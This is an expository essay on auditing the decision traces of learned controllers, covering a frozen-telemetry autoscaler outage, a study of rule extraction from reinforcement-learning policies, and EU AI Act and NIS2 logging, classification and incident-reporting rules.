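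| Utilisation stayed within its limit | Divide the load balancer's requests by the number of working replicas | It was above 90% for more than five minutes, against a permitted two | Nothing important about this incident |
| Checkout can still meet its four-week objective | Count the failed attempts | There were 1,725, out of a budget of 3,000 | Failures in the rest of the four weeks |

The trace's utilisation field would have misled the auditor, because it shows 50% until 18:05. The timestamps show that all 16 decisions from 18:01:00 to 18:04:45 used a reading taken at 18:00:45, before demand rose at 18:01. The policy therefore acted as if demand were still low and removed one replica every 45 seconds, going from 16 to 10 without breaking the limit on removals. By 18:04 there were too few replicas for the 12 new requests arriving each second. Retries then pushed the total to 26 a second,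 so the tripling in requests that the operator blamed for the outage was mostly a result of the outage.

To test this explanation, the auditor replays the same minutes in a simulator with fresh readings. No requests had failed before 18:04, so the recorded demand up to then contains no retries. After that, the auditor uses only first attempts as the demand. In the replay, the policy receives readings at 18:01:15 showing fifteen replicas at 80% utilisation, and adds one. Utilisation stays below 90% and no request fails. This is good evidence that the outage would not have happened with working telemetry, assuming shoppers would have sent the same new requests.

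The trace records which limits file was in force that evening, and the auditor finds that this file sets no maximum age for readings. The trace does not show why the readings froze, so somebody has to examine the monitoring system's logs. The frozen feed, the missing age check and a policy trained on instant readings all contributed to the incident. Choosing which of them to call the cause is partly a decision about who should have prevented it.

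It is also unclear what the staff knew. An alert about the frozen feed may have reached an engineer who lacked the authority to switch to the fallback. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that ordinary system logs miss such failures of delegation and oversight, even when they record every input, output and error. The shop could record who received each alert, what they were allowed to do and when they responded.

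### Shared rules, different behaviour

The audit covers ten minutes of one policy's operation. The operator may want to extend its conclusions to a retrained version, perhaps arguing that both versions follow the same general rules. Liu's September 2026 study gives a reason for caution. Liu divides auditability into six properties and tests each separately on two small control benchmarks, CartPole (balancing a pole) and Acrobot (swinging up a two-part pendulum). Liu trained eight policies for each task from different random seeds.

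| Property | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trace integrity | Do the hash chains and the simulator replay match the record? | Yes, on both tasks |
| Lossless coding | Can a program restore the compressed trace exactly? | Yes, on both tasks |
| Rule coverage | How often does a rule extracted from the traces apply in new runs? | 98.3% of steps on CartPole, 95.7% on Acrobot |
| Behavioural agreement | Do two policies choose the same action in fresh states? | 51.4% of the time, for one pair on CartPole |
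| Composition quality | How well does a policy built from all the extracted rules perform? | 206 out of 500 on CartPole, where four of the original policies scored 500 |
| Value-model reliability | Are estimates of future reward good enough for choosing actions? | No, on both tasks |

To extract the rules, Liu divided each of CartPole's four measurements into four ranges, which gives 256 combinations. A combination produced a rule if the policy chose the same action there at least eight times and at least 70% of the time. The overlap between two policies is the number of rules they share divided by the number of distinct rules in both sets combined. It averaged 0.56 across all pairs of policies on CartPole, but only 0.096 on Acrobot.

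Liu then compared two of the CartPole policies more closely. Their overlap was 0.58, and their rules gave the same action in all 77 combinations that both sets covered. Yet in 10,000 fresh states, half from each policy's own runs, the two policies chose the same action only 51.4% of the time. CartPole has two actions, and guessing the one that each policy chose most often in its own runs would have been right 51.3% of the time.

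The policies behaved very differently in states taken from each other's runs. In the 5,000 states from one policy's runs, that policy chose left and right almost equally often, while the other chose the same direction 4,994 times. Liu suspects that the coarse grid is also part of the explanation, since two policies can share a rule for a combination and still disagree about most of the states inside it. The source of the rules may matter too, because they summarise choices made throughout training, some of them random, whereas the comparison concerns what the finished policies prefer.

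One pair of policies on a toy task is enough to show that the inference can fail, but not how often it fails in a data centre. Even if two versions of the autoscaler both follow the rule "add a replica when utilisation is high", an auditor still has to test the new one.

Extracted rules can also become self-confirming. In another experiment, Liu constrained policies with rules extracted from their own training logs, and updated the rules as training continued. About 68% of the observations behind the final rules came from actions the rules had forced, and new data never overturned a rule. A trace that contains only executed actions has a similar defect, because it reflects the code that limits the policy's actions as well as the policy.

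### The EU's logging rules

The European Union's AI Act is the main law that would require some operators to keep such traces. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, which includes cloud services and data centres. Other high-risk uses include road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

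The logging rule in the European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to allow "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system once it is on the market, and monitor its operation, according to RGPD's copy of *Article 12*. The rule prescribes particular fields only for remote biometric identification, so a data-centre operator must work out which fields serve these purposes.

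*Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP, cites Article 26(6) as requiring organisations that use a high-risk system to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That is long enough to investigate most outages but short for estimating how rare they are. By the rule of three, a six-month record with no failures is compatible with a rate of up to six failures a year.

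These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, moved the date for this category to 2 December 2027. Delays in writing technical standards were one reason. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then. The rest were still in development.

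A high-risk system already in service on the December date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The amendment does not specify whether routine retraining is a significant design change. The answer could determine whether the logging duty ever applies to an autoscaler that gets new weights every quarter.

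### Is an efficiency controller a safety component?

Learned controllers in data centres mostly exist to save energy or computing capacity. Under the amended definition, a component can count as a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety or to property, or if its failure may endanger "the health and safety of persons or property". The amendment excludes systems used only for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

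The checkout autoscaler is almost certainly outside the category. A shop's checkout is not critical digital infrastructure, and its failure costs sales.

A cooling controller in a large cloud data centre is a harder case because its purpose is efficiency, but a serious failure could overheat the equipment. The definition mentions property, which includes servers, but the paragraph that overrides the exclusion mentions only health and safety. It is therefore unclear whether damage to equipment alone would override the exclusion.

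The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) came out in May, before the amendment. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In the draft's examples, a fire-alarm controller in a cloud computing centre is high-risk, but systems that optimise a network or predict its load are not. The law firm Cuatrecasas reads the draft as limiting this classification to systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, which would exclude functions aimed at optimisation.

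Two of the Commission's other examples are closer to cooling. It considers a system that adjusts traffic lights to have a direct effect on safety, unlike software that only analyses traffic flow. This suggests that a cooling controller that sets temperatures itself also has a direct effect. In the other example, software that forecasts demand to optimise an electricity grid has no direct safety function, because separate systems handle the core ones. The operator of a plant with independent temperature limits and a tested fallback could make the same argument.

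On this reading, a learned controller is probably a safety component if it has sole control of the cooling and its failure could injure people or start a fire. It is probably not one if it only saves energy and independent protections are in place. If those protections are ordinary hand-written code, the Act's logging rule may cover neither part of a well-designed plant, because the controller is not a safety component and the code is not an AI system. The auditor would then depend on the operator's contracts and internal policies for access to a trace.

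### Reporting an incident

The EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, applies to cloud and data-centre providers whether or not they use AI. A loss of availability can count as an incident even if there was no attacker. As adopted, Article 23 requires a provider to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. The final report must include the likely root cause.

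Article 73 of the AI Act adds a duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. The deadline is normally 15 days, but it is two days if the incident is a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

A good decision trace makes these deadlines easier to meet. In the Friday outage, the timestamps would have shown within minutes that the readings were frozen. Without them, the operator might have blamed a surge in demand in its first notification.

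### Storage, privacy and secrecy

Storage limits rarely justify keeping a poor trace of the autoscaler's decisions. At 500 bytes per record, 5,760 decisions a day take up about one gigabyte a year, and a thousand services would need about a terabyte. Ordinary compression cut Liu's CartPole traces from 61.3 megabytes to 12.3, while a specially designed format produced a slightly larger file. But a network controller that makes a decision every hundredth of a second would produce more than four gigabytes a day for each connection at the same record size. Its operator might keep full records around alarms and sample the rest. The sample should be random and its rate known, so that an auditor can still estimate how common ordinary behaviour is.

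Privacy is a bigger problem for the request log than for the decision trace. Replica counts reveal nothing about individual shoppers, but the identifiers that distinguish retries from new requests may be personal data. The shop may have to delete them later, and deleting a record breaks a simple hash chain. One solution is to chain the hash of each record instead of the record itself. The shop can then delete the record and keep its hash, so the rest of the chain remains checkable. If an identifier is guessable, the shop also needs to add a random number to the record before hashing it. Otherwise, an outsider could try every possible identifier until one produced the same hash. The shop deletes the random number along with the record.

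Operators also have commercial reasons for secrecy, and some good security reasons. A trace shows how much spare capacity a service keeps and how slowly it responds. An attacker who also had the policy file could search for a pattern of requests that makes the controller remove replicas at the worst moment.

An auditor can use this material without publishing it. The operator can give the auditor a hash of each policy file on the day the file enters service, then let the auditor run queries and replays on the operator's own machines. Customers can receive the number of breaches, overrides and missing records for each policy version. The auditor needs more than those totals, because the Friday outage would appear in them as one breach of the utilisation limit, with no sign that the readings had stopped.
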